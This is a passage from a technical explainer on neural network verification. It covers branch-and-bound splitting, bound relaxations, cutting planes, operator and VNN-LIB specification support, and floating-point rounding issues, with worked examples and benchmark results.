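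The guarantee also depends on the ReLU having two straight pieces. A sigmoid or a sine curve stays curved however many times its input interval is split, so its relaxation always has some error. The largest possible gap between a smooth curve and the straight line joining its ends is proportional to the square of the interval's width, so halving the interval cuts that gap to a quarter. The search will therefore end if the smallest margin is well above zero, but no fixed number of splits is enough for every instance. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the search may go on forever, approaching a violating input without reaching it.

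Zero is the only sensible place to split a ReLU, but for functions such as sine, the best point depends on the input range, so the verifier has to choose. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) compute good splitting points in advance. For each possible range, they look for the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower bounding lines, and store the results in a table. Their method, GenBaB, also splits the inputs of multiplications, which occur in transformers. On one network with sine activations, it raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%.

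Input ranges can also be split indefinitely, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every input range once gives 32 pieces for an ACAS Xu network with five inputs, and 2 to the power 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Tools therefore tend to split inputs for small controllers and ReLUs for image classifiers.

### What a single split achieves

The best triangle bound for the two-neuron example was −0.355. Whether one split can raise it depends on which ReLU the verifier splits and whether it then recomputes the ranges of the other neurons.

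Suppose the verifier splits ReLU(x + 0.1) and keeps the old ranges. In the active half, this ReLU equals x + 0.1, and the other ReLU still has its old upper line, 0.45(x + 1). The line below the margin becomes 0.55x − 0.30, which falls to −0.85 at x = −1. β-CROWN, the splitting method in α,β-CROWN, improves this bound by using the sign condition x + 0.1 ≥ 0. It subtracts β(x + 0.1) from the line, for any β ≥ 0. This is sound because x + 0.1 is never negative in this half, so the subtraction can only lower the line. With β = 0.55, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.355. The inactive half gives the same bound. The verifier now has two open subproblems, and neither has a better bound than the original.

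Recomputing the ranges changes the result, and one split is now enough to prove the property. In the inactive half, x is at most −0.1, so the input of ReLU(x − 0.1) lies in [−1.1, −0.2]. That ReLU is always inactive, and the margin is exactly 0.05. In the active half, x lies in [−0.1, 1], so the input of ReLU(x − 0.1) lies in [−0.2, 0.9]. Its new upper line is (9/11)(x + 0.1), which gives a margin of at least 0.05 + (2/11)(x + 0.1). This is never below 0.05 because x is at least −0.1.

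The verifier could also have split ReLU(x − 0.1), whose loose upper line caused the failure. Then even the old ranges are enough, with bounds of 0.05 in the inactive half and 0.25 in the active half.

A real network may have thousands of ReLUs to choose from, and testing them all would take too long. A common rule called BaBSR scores each ReLU by estimating, from the current bounds, how much a split would raise the lower bound. Xu and colleagues' comparison of verifiers included two that bounded their subproblems with linear programs. One chose splits with BaBSR, and the other used a graph neural network trained to choose them. On an easy set of CIFAR-10 instances, BaBSR needed 585 subproblems on average, and the trained network needed 301. On a hard set, 35.2% of instances timed out after an hour with BaBSR, compared with 15.6% with the trained network. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network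 Verification* (2026) presents a rule that takes more computation because it simulates several candidate splits before choosing one.

The same comparison shows that a larger tree can take less time to search. Xu and colleagues' own verifier, which used BaBSR's rule with bound propagation on a GPU, went through 2,589 subproblems on the easy set. That was more than four times as many as BaBSR with linear programs, but it finished in 12 seconds on average instead of 522.

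### How a tree reaches 2^k leaves

One split was enough for the example because only one pair of ReLUs was causing trouble. To see what happens with many such pairs, take k inputs, each in [−1, 1], and give each one a pair of identical ReLUs that cancel:

m(x) = 0.05 + [ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁)] + … + [ReLU(x_k) − ReLU(x_k)].

The margin is 0.05 everywhere, but as the previous section showed, separate triangles allow each pair to contribute as little as −0.5. After a split on either ReLU of a pair, with the ranges recomputed, the pair contributes exactly 0 in both halves. A subproblem with even one unsplit pair has a bound of −0.45 or lower, so the search cannot close a leaf until it has split every pair. Each pair doubles the number of leaves, so k pairs give 2^k leaves.

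The table gives the time needed to process the leaves alone at two speeds. The faster rate, a million subproblems per second, is close to the best in recent experiments, which used small networks for control. The slower rate, 150 per second, is roughly what Xu and colleagues' verifier achieved in 2020 on the harder CIFAR-10 instances.

| Pairs (k) | Leaves | At 1,000,000 per second | At 150 per second |
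|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1 second | 1.9 hours |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 18 minutes | 83 days |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | 13 days | 230 years |
| 60 | 1.15 × 10^18 | 36,500 years | 240 million years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more pairs in the same time. But with k added constraints, each stating that the two ReLUs in a pair have equal outputs, the verifier could prove the property without any splits.

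So the cause of a timeout is often a loose relaxation. On this instance, the same looseness would make a one-pass tool print "unknown" within a fraction of a second and a complete tool time out after hours. Real networks are less regular than this example, but the CIFAR-10 results of Chiu and colleagues fit the pattern. Their tighter relaxation certified about three times as many images without splitting as β-CROWN did with splitting.

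Better relaxations can shrink many search trees, but probably not all. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the exponential worst case to the NP-hardness of the problem.

### Recomputing ranges cheaply

In the two-neuron example, the split produced a proof only with new ranges. Most implementations still keep the ranges from their first pass, because recomputing them for every subproblem takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per subproblem and the paper's shortcut takes 0.3 seconds.

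The shortcut reuses linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. Bound propagation gives every hidden neuron a linear function of the inputs that is never greater than the neuron's value. If a split requires the neuron's value to be at most zero, this function must also be at most zero, which gives a linear inequality on the inputs. In relaxed clipping, the verifier uses this inequality to shrink the box of allowed inputs, then evaluates the stored bounds again over the smaller box. Complete clipping takes more computation and applies the inequalities directly when computing each neuron's bounds, without first enclosing the remaining inputs in a box.

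A verifier that splits the input range can use the bound on the margin itself to discard inputs where the property is already proven. In the two-neuron example, choosing slope 0 for the lower line of ReLU(x + 0.1) gave a lower bound of −0.45x − 0.40 on the margin. Its minimum of −0.85 is too low to prove the property over the whole range, but the bound is positive wherever x is below about −0.89, so the property holds there. Slope 1 gave 0.55x − 0.30, which is positive above about 0.55. The verifier can discard both ends and continue with the part in between, where its next relaxation will be tighter.

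Zhou, Chavez and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN and tested it on three competition benchmarks. The lsnc benchmark requires stability proofs for neural controllers, acasxu uses collision-avoidance networks, and nn4sys uses networks that perform tasks in computer systems. The table shows the total number of subproblems and the total time on the instances that each version proved.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
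|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 92.4 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On lsnc, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but cut the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the running time. It proved one more instance on acasxu and the same number as before on lsnc and nn4sys.

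The benefit was much larger on harder problems. One task was to prove the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN reached its three-day time limit. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping, after 2.6 billion subproblems, and in 22 hours with complete clipping, after 1.1 billion. On a version of the task with a larger region of starting states, only complete clipping succeeded, in 29 hours.

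### Learning from finished branches

In the basic algorithm, a proof in one branch has no effect on the others. Cutting planes, or cuts, let other branches use what was learned from that proof. A cut is an extra linear constraint that tightens the relaxation without removing any possible counterexample.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derive cuts from subproblems that the search has already proved. Suppose it has proved a subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active. If z₁ and z₃ are indicators that equal 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, the cut is

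z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1.

It may exclude many inputs, but all of them are inputs for which the property has a proof.

In this raw form, the cut is of little use to the tree it came from. If the search split neuron 1 first, every subproblem on the other side already has z₁ = 1, which satisfies the cut. The method, called BICCOS, therefore tries to shorten each cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the remaining ones still give a proof. If neuron 3 alone is enough, the cut becomes z₃ ≥ 1, which fixes that neuron's sign everywhere. BICCOS also grows several shallow trees before the main search, because a cut from one tree is valid in all the others.

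On the competition's 2024 benchmark for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, BICCOS raised the number of proved instances from 119 to 125. Attacks showed that at most 168 could be proved. On a similar benchmark, TinyImageNet, the number rose from 135 to 140, out of at most 157. The networks in these benchmarks have 14 to 32 million parameters, and an older method that generates cuts with a general-purpose integer programming solver didn't help on either benchmark. The largest gain was on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where the share of proved images rose from 47.5% to 54.5%. When Zhou, Chavez and colleagues reran the two methods for their own paper, the share rose from 47.0% to 51.0%, so the size of the benefit depends on the setup. Attacks showed that at most 65% of the images could be proved for this network, so more than a tenth of the images remained undecided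 in both sets of results.

Cuts of this kind would not help in the example with k pairs. Removing any split from a leaf returns its bound to −0.45 or worse, so no cut can be shortened, and each cut rules out only the leaf it came from.

BICCOS can learn from a branch only after the search has proved it. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, gather information in advance by tentatively fixing each unstable ReLU as active and then as inactive, running a quick bounding pass each time, and recording which other ReLUs this forces. In the two-neuron example, making ReLU(x − 0.1) active forces ReLU(x + 0.1) to be active too. A logic solver can then reject the empty leaf described above without a linear program. The recorded implications also help shorten cuts. Davis and Wu added the method to Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which then proved up to 34% more instances.

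A verifier can also reuse results from earlier runs. Many analyses involve a series of related queries about one network, such as a search for the largest change to an image that leaves its class the same. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store the sign combinations that Marabou has ruled out, which they call conflicts. A conflict remains valid if the new query allows only inputs that the old one allowed and counts no additional outputs as violations. Conflicts found for changes of up to 0.05 therefore carry over to changes of up to 0.03, but not the other way round.

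On an MNIST network, Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the largest safe change to each of 1,000 images. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of completed searches from 160 to 185. A second test checked stability conditions for a spacecraft docking controller. Marabou ran each query for five seconds and halved the input region whenever it timed out. Reusing the conflicts from the unfinished run on each half cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds. A run that times out can save work later if the tool keeps what it has ruled out.

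### Search order

A counterexample ends the search at once, so the order in which the verifier explores subproblems matters on a violated instance. Two related methods from 2025 pick the subproblem that looks most likely to contain a counterexample. One is ABONN, introduced in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It scores each open subproblem by how negative its bound is and how many splits produced it, weighted equally by default. After many splits, little of the relaxation's error remains, so a bound that is still negative is more likely to come from a real violation. ABONN also occasionally visits less promising branches, in case the score is misleading.

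Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, use a similar score in a tool called Oliva. On 690 MNIST and CIFAR-10 instances, Oliva was up to 80 times as fast as a plain search that took subproblems in order of arrival, with a median speedup of about 2.2 times. On one CIFAR-10 network, Oliva solved 154 of 173 instances within 1,000 seconds, while the plain search solved 42. α,β-CROWN solved 58, but it is built for GPUs and the tests ran on eight CPU cores. On at least one MNIST instance, Oliva took about 50 times as long as the plain search.

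Oliva's gains came mostly from violated instances. On instances where the property held, it was about as fast as the plain search. This is expected, because a proof needs a positive bound on every leaf, and visiting the leaves in a different order doesn't reduce their number. In the example with k pairs, every order leads to the same 2^k leaves.

Order can still affect a proof indirectly. Fukuda and colleagues found that ABONN was also faster on proved instances for one deep CIFAR-10 network, and they suggest that the new order led the splitting rule to choose better ReLUs. Order also matters when branches share cuts. BICCOS works through the tree level by level because subproblems near the root have few sign conditions, so they give cuts that are short and apply widely.

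### Running out of memory

A run can also fail with most of its time unused, because the open subproblems no longer fit in memory. For each one, the verifier has to store the splits that define it and usually the ranges of its neurons. Shi and colleagues store a lower and an upper bound for the neurons in every open subproblem. For a network with 100,000 neurons, two 4-byte bounds per neuron take up 0.8 MB per subproblem, so a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, a common size, can hold 30,000 subproblems. A search that goes level by level and proves nothing exceeds that limit after 15 levels, when it has 32,768 subproblems open.

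A depth-first search, which always continues with the newest subproblem, needs much less memory. In the example with 30 pairs, it never has more than 31 subproblems open, whereas a level-by-level search ends up with about a billion. But it takes just as long to complete the proof, and it loses the short, widely applicable cuts that BICCOS finds near the root. Another option is to keep the list of open subproblems in the computer's main memory and copy only the current batch to the GPU. This leaves room for more subproblems, but the list can still outgrow main memory.

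Computing the bounds also takes memory, and on large networks the verifier can run out before the first split. Linear bound propagation works backwards through the network with a table of coefficients. The table has one row for each quantity to be bounded and one column for each neuron in the current layer. Bounding the final margin of a ten-class network takes only nine rows, one per rival class, or 3.6 MB for a layer of 100,000 neurons. But bounding every neuron in another layer of 100,000 takes 10 billion entries, or 40 GB. Tools reduce this by computing the rows in groups, skipping neurons that a faster method has already shown to be stable, and exploiting the many zeros in convolutional layers. Interval bounds avoid the problem because they need only two numbers per neuron, but they are much looser.

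The simplest remedy for running out of memory is a smaller batch. A batch of 400 subproblems with 3.6 MB tables needs 1.4 GB for the tables alone, and a batch of 100 needs a quarter of that. The bounds don't change, but the GPU needs four times as many passes to search the same tree. This adds little time if the larger batch kept the GPU fully busy, but if the smaller batch leaves much of the GPU idle, the search slows down, and a run that would have stopped with a memory error may time out instead. GenBaB automatically adjusts its batch size to fit the available memory.

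The adjustable slopes of α-CROWN can also use a lot of memory. To get the tightest ranges, the verifier optimises a separate set of slopes for each neuron it bounds. If a layer has 10,000 neurons and each has its own slopes for 10,000 ReLUs in an earlier layer, the verifier stores 100 million slopes, which take 400 MB, plus the optimiser's own data. α,β-CROWN has a setting that shares slopes between neurons, and a single set shared by the whole layer would take 40 KB.

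Sharing slopes makes the bounds looser, because the best slope differs between neurons. For example, if r = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], the next layer might compute r − 0.9x and r − 0.1x, neither of which is ever negative. With the lower line r ≥ ax, a slope of 0.9 gives the exact lower bound of 0 for r − 0.9x, and a slope of 0.1 does the same for r − 0.1x. If they share a slope, the best compromise is 0.5, and both lower bounds fall to −0.4. Looser bounds lead to more unstable neurons and more splits, so a longer list of subproblems may use up the memory saved in each one.

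## Layers and specifications the tool cannot handle

Splitting helps only if the tool can load the network, bound every operator in it and interpret the specification. When the tool has no rule for an operator or a constraint, the run may stop with an error within a second or continue and print "unknown", depending on which rule is missing.

### What it takes to support an operator

To handle an operator fully, a verifier needs code that reads it from the ONNX file, a sound bound on its output, and a way to split it when the bound is too loose.

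If a tool has no code to read a layer, it usually rejects the network at loading. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* describes two ways to load a file. One uses MATLAB's importer and then converts the result, and the user has to specify the order of the input's dimensions. The other uses a dedicated converter. A network that fails to load one way may therefore load the other way.

Some networks are hard to express in ONNX. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac et al., 2024) gives the example of Decima, a graph neural network that schedules jobs on shared computing clusters. Marabou's users had to enter it by hand as constraints through the tool's Python interface. Marabou then proved for most of the job profiles that cluster users cannot get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating what they need, and found violations for some others.

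A tool may be able to read an operator that it cannot bound. According to its documentation, pyNeVer, an open-source verification package, can convert every layer in the VNN-LIB standard but can verify only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. If a tool doesn't check for unsupported operators when it loads a network, it crashes when bound propagation reaches one. By then it may already have searched for a counterexample, which only requires running the network and perhaps computing gradients, so it can return "violated" on a network for which it could never return "proved".

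If a tool can bound an operator but not split it, the run can end with neither an error nor a verdict. Marabou splits piecewise-linear operators such as ReLU and maximum into cases, each of which is linear. It replaces other nonlinear operators with a relaxation, which Wu and colleagues report it can refine only for sigmoid and tanh. Marabou can also divide the input ranges, but its parallel mode does this by default only for networks with ten inputs or fewer. On a larger network with a softmax, the search can split every ReLU and still have a negative bound, which does not prove the property.

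### Polynomial activations

Some networks use polynomials such as x² as activations, for example because they must run on encrypted data, where many schemes allow only additions and multiplications. A square is easy to bound with straight lines, because over any range the curve lies above each of its tangents and below the line that joins its endpoints. But each piece is still curved after the range is split, so a tool that handles only piecewise-linear splits has no rule for splitting it.

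Let x range over [−1, 1] and let the margin be

m(x) = (x + 0.1)² − (x − 0.1)² + 0.45.

Multiplying out gives 0.4x + 0.45, which is never below 0.05, so the property holds. A verifier that bounds the two squares separately has to replace the second with the straight line above it, which exceeds the curve by 1 − x². The relaxed margin is then x² + 0.4x − 0.55, which has a minimum of −0.59 at x = −0.2.

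This network contains no ReLUs, so a tool that splits only ReLUs has nothing to split and prints "unknown" with nearly all of its time left. A tool that can halve the range of x proves the right half immediately, with a bound of 0.36. The left half has a bound of −0.04, so the tool halves it again and gets bounds of 0.0475 and 0.2475, which complete the proof.

The bound also depends on how the ONNX file represents x². An exporter may use the power operator with exponent 2 or the multiplication operator with x as both factors. For x in [−1, 1], an interval rule for squares gives [0, 1], but a rule for products that treats the factors as independent gives [−1, 1], which includes negative values that x² cannot take.

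### Max pooling

Max pooling, a common step in image classifiers, shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The maximum is piecewise linear, so a verifier can split it into cases, one for each entry of the window that could be the largest. For y = max(x₁, x₂), Marabou adds the variables y − x₁ and y − x₂. Neither can be negative and one must be zero, so the split has two cases, each setting a different variable to zero.

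A tool without a rule for the maximum can use the equivalent ReLU formula from an earlier section, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For two numbers in [0, 1], the triangle relaxation then gives an upper bound of 1.5. A 2 × 2 pixel window needs two rounds of the formula, first for each pair and then for the two results, which raises the upper bound to 2.25. A dedicated rule gives the exact bound of 1, because the maximum can't exceed the largest upper bound among its inputs. The rewritten network loads in more tools, but it may need many more splits.

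### Softmax attention

A verifier that supports matrix multiplication in ordinary layers can still fail on an attention layer, the central component of a transformer. An attention layer multiplies pairs of computed vectors to get scores, turns the scores into shares with a softmax, and uses the shares to average another set of computed vectors. ONNX represents these products with the same matrix multiplication operator it uses for an ordinary layer with fixed weights. Multiplying by fixed weights is an affine operation, but in attention both factors depend on the input, so the verifier needs a bound for products.

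If the tool has no rule for softmax, the user can rewrite it with exponentials, a sum and a division. Take two scores, s₁ and s₂, both in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic puts each exponential between 0.37 and 2.72 and their sum between 0.74 and 5.44. The largest possible quotient is then 3.69, although a share can never exceed 1. A different formula for the first share,

1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)),

gives the correct maximum of 0.88 with the same interval arithmetic, because each score appears in it only once.

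Even when the range for each share is correct, the bound on the average is too loose, because separate ranges don't force the shares to sum to 1. Splitting can reduce this error only if the tool can divide the ranges of the scores or of the quantities used to compute them, as GenBaB does for products.

The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed a competition benchmark of simplified vision transformers. According to the team's description, reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, the networks have only two or three layers and use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. Batch normalisation in a trained network is affine because it uses stored constants, whereas layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input. Of the seven tools in the 2025 competition, only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered this benchmark, by their developers' accounts.

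### Which tools accept which layers

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compared eight complete verifiers and ran each one only on networks whose layers it could process. The tests covered 79 image classifiers from the verification literature, with 100 images for each. The specification allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.012. König kept the tools' default settings, as a typical user would. The last two columns show how many instances at least one compatible tool solved, first for CPU tools and then for GPU tools.

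| Network | Compatible CPU tools | Compatible GPU tools | MNIST solved | CIFAR-10 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | BaBSB, Marabou, Neurify, nnenum, VeriNet | BaDNB, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB | 1,913 and 2,308 of 2,500 | 972 and 2,364 of 2,500 |
| ReLU with max pooling | Marabou | BaDNB, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB | 5 and 128 of 400 | 0 and 64 of 100 |
| Tanh | VeriNet | α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB | 556 and 319 of 600 | 0 and 497 of 600 |
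| Sigmoid | Marabou, VeriNet | α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB | 581 and 307 of 600 | 0 and 547 of 600 |

All eight tools could process plain ReLU networks, but only three could process tanh. Supporting a layer type didn't guarantee a verdict. Marabou was the only CPU tool that accepted max pooling, and it solved 5 of 500 instances. VeriNet solved more instances than the two GPU tools combined on the MNIST networks with tanh, but none on the CIFAR-10 networks with tanh.

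Lists of supported operators go out of date as developers add more, and they can differ between versions of a tool. For example, König lists nnenum as compatible only with plain ReLU networks, but nnenum's developers entered it in the 2025 competition's VGGNet-16 benchmark, whose network has max pooling layers.

### What VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express

The tool also has to support everything in the specification, and some properties can't be expressed in the specification language at all. VNN-LIB 1.0 is based on linear arithmetic over real numbers and assumes one network with one input array and one output array. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists the restriction to a single network among the format's main weaknesses. A specification also can't introduce its own variables. If a network's inputs x₀ and x₁ are the sum and difference of two physical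 quantities, a and b, a user who wants to require that a and b be positive has to solve for them first and write x₀ + x₁ > 0 and x₀ − x₁ > 0.

Benchmark authors usually got around these limits by building part of the specification into the network. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the authors' accounts of three such cases.

The ml4acopf benchmark uses networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. The goal is to verify that the predictions nearly satisfy physical constraints, such as the balance of power at each point of the grid. These constraints contain sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB cannot express. Each network therefore has a second part that calculates how far the prediction violates the constraints, and the specification only has to limit that number. The prediction part uses only affine maps and ReLUs, but the added part uses sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines, so the workaround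 requires operators that many tools lack.

LinearizeNN concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its authors had approximated the controller f with linear formulas and wanted to prove that the error stays within limits:

L ≤ f(x) − (Ax + b) ≤ U.

This condition compares the output with the input, which could not be expressed in VNN-LIB. The workaround adds a skip connection, which copies the input past the other layers, and a final affine layer, which combines the copy with the controller's output. The condition can then be written as fixed limits on the new network's outputs alone.

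NN4Sys includes learned indexes, which are networks that predict where a record sits in a database. The original design is a tree of networks in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers did not support this selection step, so NN4Sys uses one larger network trained to predict the position by itself.

All three workarounds produce a file that differs from the deployed one. In ml4acopf and LinearizeNN, the larger file still contains the original network, so a proof about the file also applies to the original if the added part is correct. In NN4Sys, the single network computes a different function from the tree, so proving that the network's errors are small does not prove anything about the tree.

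*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes software that automates this kind of embedding. Users write specifications in a richer language than VNN-LIB, and the platform translates the parts that VNN-LIB cannot express into ONNX operators and attaches them to the network. In one example, one network's output feeds a second network, and the platform combines both into a third. ONNX also has an operator for conditionals, so the platform can in principle embed them too, but this helps only if the chosen verifier can bound that operator. How much of a specification to embed remains an open question, partly because it affects how hard the instance is to solve.

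### When rewriting preserves the meaning

Some rewrites change the operators without changing the function. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a stored mean μ, divides by a stored standard deviation σ, multiplies by a constant γ and adds a constant β. If it follows an affine layer, the two together compute

γ(Wv + b − μ)/σ + β = (γW/σ)v + γ(b − μ)/σ + β,

which is another affine layer. pyNeVer includes a conversion that merges the two in this way for fully connected layers. The authors of the competition's TLLVerifyBench benchmark made a similar change to networks that consist of several parallel paths. Many tools accept only a single chain of fully connected layers, so the authors stacked the paths into one chain with large matrices that are mostly zeros. Both conversions are exact over the real numbers, though they can change the rounding.

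Whether a rewrite is safe can also depend on the specification. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which users often remove before verification. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so removing it doesn't affect a specification about the predicted class. But a specification that the probability of "cat" must be at least 0.9 has to be restated in terms of scores. With two classes, it is equivalent to requiring that the score for "cat" exceed the other by at least ln 9, or about 2.20. With ten classes, no condition on a single score difference is equivalent, but the requirement holds whenever the score for "cat" exceeds each of the other nine by at least ln 81, or about 4.39. Proving this stronger condition proves the original one, but a counterexample to it may still satisfy the original, so the user has to check any counterexample on the original network.

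Other rewrites replace part of the system with an approximation. In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, the task is to prove that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. The α,β-CROWN team approximated the quadrotor's motion with a small trained ReLU network to keep trigonometric functions out of the instance. If the rewritten margin is known to differ from the original by at most δ on every allowed input, then a lower bound greater than δ on the rewritten margin proves the original property. The team's description of the benchmark gives no bound on the approximation error, so a proof applies only to the approximate quadrotor.

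Running both versions of a network on many inputs can expose a faulty conversion, but it can't prove that the two agree everywhere. A mistake is most dangerous when the verdict is "proved", because the user then has no counterexample to rerun on the deployed network, a check that works provided the inputs haven't changed.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the language in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* in December 2025. It has the formal grammar that version 1.0 lacked, and Roy and colleagues published its theory in May 2026. A specification starts with the version number, declares each network with the shapes and number types of its inputs and outputs, and then lists the conditions. The number types determine whether the tool should reason about the computer's rounded numbers or exact real numbers, which matters when margins are small.

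A specification can now refer to several networks or several runs of the same one. For example, to prove that a network's output never falls when an input rises, a verifier has to compare two runs. In version 1.0, the user had to merge two copies of the network into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the tool then verifies a file nobody deploys and that it can't share bounds between the copies. In version 2.0, the user can declare that two networks are the same file, or that they have the same structure but different weights, as happens after retraining. The tool can use this to transfer bounds from one network to the other.

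Specifications can also constrain hidden layers, but they have to refer to an intermediate result by its name in the ONNX file. If a user exports the network again under new names, such a constraint can fail to load. The tool matches inputs and outputs by their order in the file, so a specification that constrains only those can be kept when the names change.

The new version would make some of the competition's workarounds unnecessary. LinearizeNN's comparison of outputs with inputs can now be written as an ordinary condition. The tree in NN4Sys could be declared as several networks, with a condition for each branch. But ml4acopf would still need its extra layers, because the grammar allows sums, differences and products of variables but no sines or cosines.

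A new specification language doesn't give existing tools new abilities. VNN-LIB offers a Python package that converts specifications into the form used in earlier competitions, a list of alternatives that each consist of simple conditions joined by "and". The conversion can make a specification much longer. If a specification requires 20 conditions at once and each can be met in two ways, the list has 2^20 alternatives, more than a million. A short specification can therefore use up the time limit before the tool has computed any bounds.

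### Declaring what a tool supports

Until recently, users often had to run a tool to find out whether it accepted their network. VNN-LIB 2.0 adds a standard command, "supports", that reports a tool's capabilities. Roy and colleagues give the example of a tool that accepts only specifications with a single network, which the command would report. Developers can therefore adopt the new language without implementing all of it.

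It is less clear what such a tool should print if it receives an unsupported specification anyway. In Roy and colleagues' formal account, a tool either judges a query unsatisfiable or produces an input that satisfies it, with no third result for queries it can't process. They call for an error in one case, when the files for several networks use different versions of ONNX's operator definitions. They refer readers to the full standard for details of the command line. Their account therefore gives no reason to assume that a tool will print "unsupported" instead of "unknown".

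The VNN-LIB Solver Database, built in 2026, collects the output of the "supports" command. When developers submit a new release of a tool, an automated process installs it, runs the command, records the output and removes the tool. Users can then search for all tools listed as supporting, for instance, convolution and polynomial arithmetic, which can rule out unsuitable tools before a run. But the entries are self-reported, and even when an entry is accurate, the tool's bound for a supported operator may be too loose to prove anything useful.

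## Margins too small for the arithmetic

A verifier can have tight bounds, a rule for every operator and plenty of time, and still return "unknown" because the smallest margin is close to zero. Once the accumulated rounding error is as large as the margin, the margin's computed sign is unreliable.

### A margin that depends on the order of addition

Machine-learning libraries use 32-bit floating-point numbers by default. This format keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. The gap is about 0.00000012 just above 1 and 0.00000048 between 4 and 8. Just above 2^24, or 16,777,216, it is 2, so the format can't represent 16,777,217.

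Suppose a network computes the score for cat as 1 + a + b and the score for dog as a constant 1. The inputs a and b can each take any value from 2^-24 to 0.1. In exact arithmetic, the score for cat is always higher by at least 2^-23, about 0.00000012, so the property that cat outscores dog holds.

Two correct 32-bit implementations of the same network can differ on whether a property holds. Suppose the property requires the score 1 + a + b to exceed a second score of 1, where a and b are both 2^-24. A program that adds from left to right starts with 1 + 2^-24, which is exactly halfway between the neighbouring 32-bit numbers 1 and 1 + 2^-23. The standard rule for ties rounds it to 1. Adding b gives 1 again for the same reason, so the margin is 0 and the property fails. A program that adds a and b first gets 2^-23 and then 1 + 2^-23, which it can store exactly, so its margin is positive and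 the property holds.

### How the run ends without a verdict

A counterexample search that adds from left to right finds the tie and records a = b = 2^-24 as a counterexample. If the tool then reruns the network in software that adds in the other order, the margin is positive and the tool has to discard the candidate, leaving it with no counterexample and perhaps no proof.

A tool can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but the wider bounds can make the proof fail. At the input a = b = 2^-24, adding the terms of the cat score from left to right with this rounding gives a range from 1 to 1 + 2^-22, so the margin there lies between 0 and 2^-22. That range is correct, but a lower bound of 0 doesn't prove that the margin is positive.

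The precaution widens the bounds more on a real layer. When a program adds up n products in 32-bit floating point, the standard worst-case limit on its error is about n × 2^-24 times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 1,000 products whose absolute values sum to 20, the limit is about 0.0012. Actual errors are usually far smaller, but a sound bound has to allow for the worst case.

Verifiers that use linear or mixed-integer programming usually pass the problem to a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi. By default, Gurobi accepts a solution that breaks a constraint by up to 10^-6. If it reports a smallest margin of 4 × 10^-7, the true minimum may be positive or negative, and a cautious verifier will return unknown. A small margin can also keep the solver from finishing in time. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports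 that the solver often became extremely slow when the margin was close to zero, so a margin problem can look like an ordinary timeout.

### The function and the program

The weights of a network define a function on real numbers. The program that runs the network only approximates that function, so a property can hold for one and fail for the other. In the cat example, the property holds for the function and fails for the program that adds from left to right.

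The reverse can also happen. Let x range over [0, 1] and let the margin be

m(x) = 0.5 − ((x + 2^24) − 2^24).

In exact arithmetic, the margin is 0.5 − x, which falls to −0.5 at x = 1, so the property is violated. In 32-bit arithmetic, x + 2^24 rounds to 2^24 for every allowed x, so the program's margin is always 0.5 and the property holds. The rounding error is as large as 1 because a small number is added to a very large one.

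*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using SoftSign, a common activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|). Over the real numbers, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but one of about 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. The denominator for the larger input should be 16.00000286. The nearest 32-bit numbers are 16.00000191 and 16.00000381, and the program rounds up, which makes the quotient too small.

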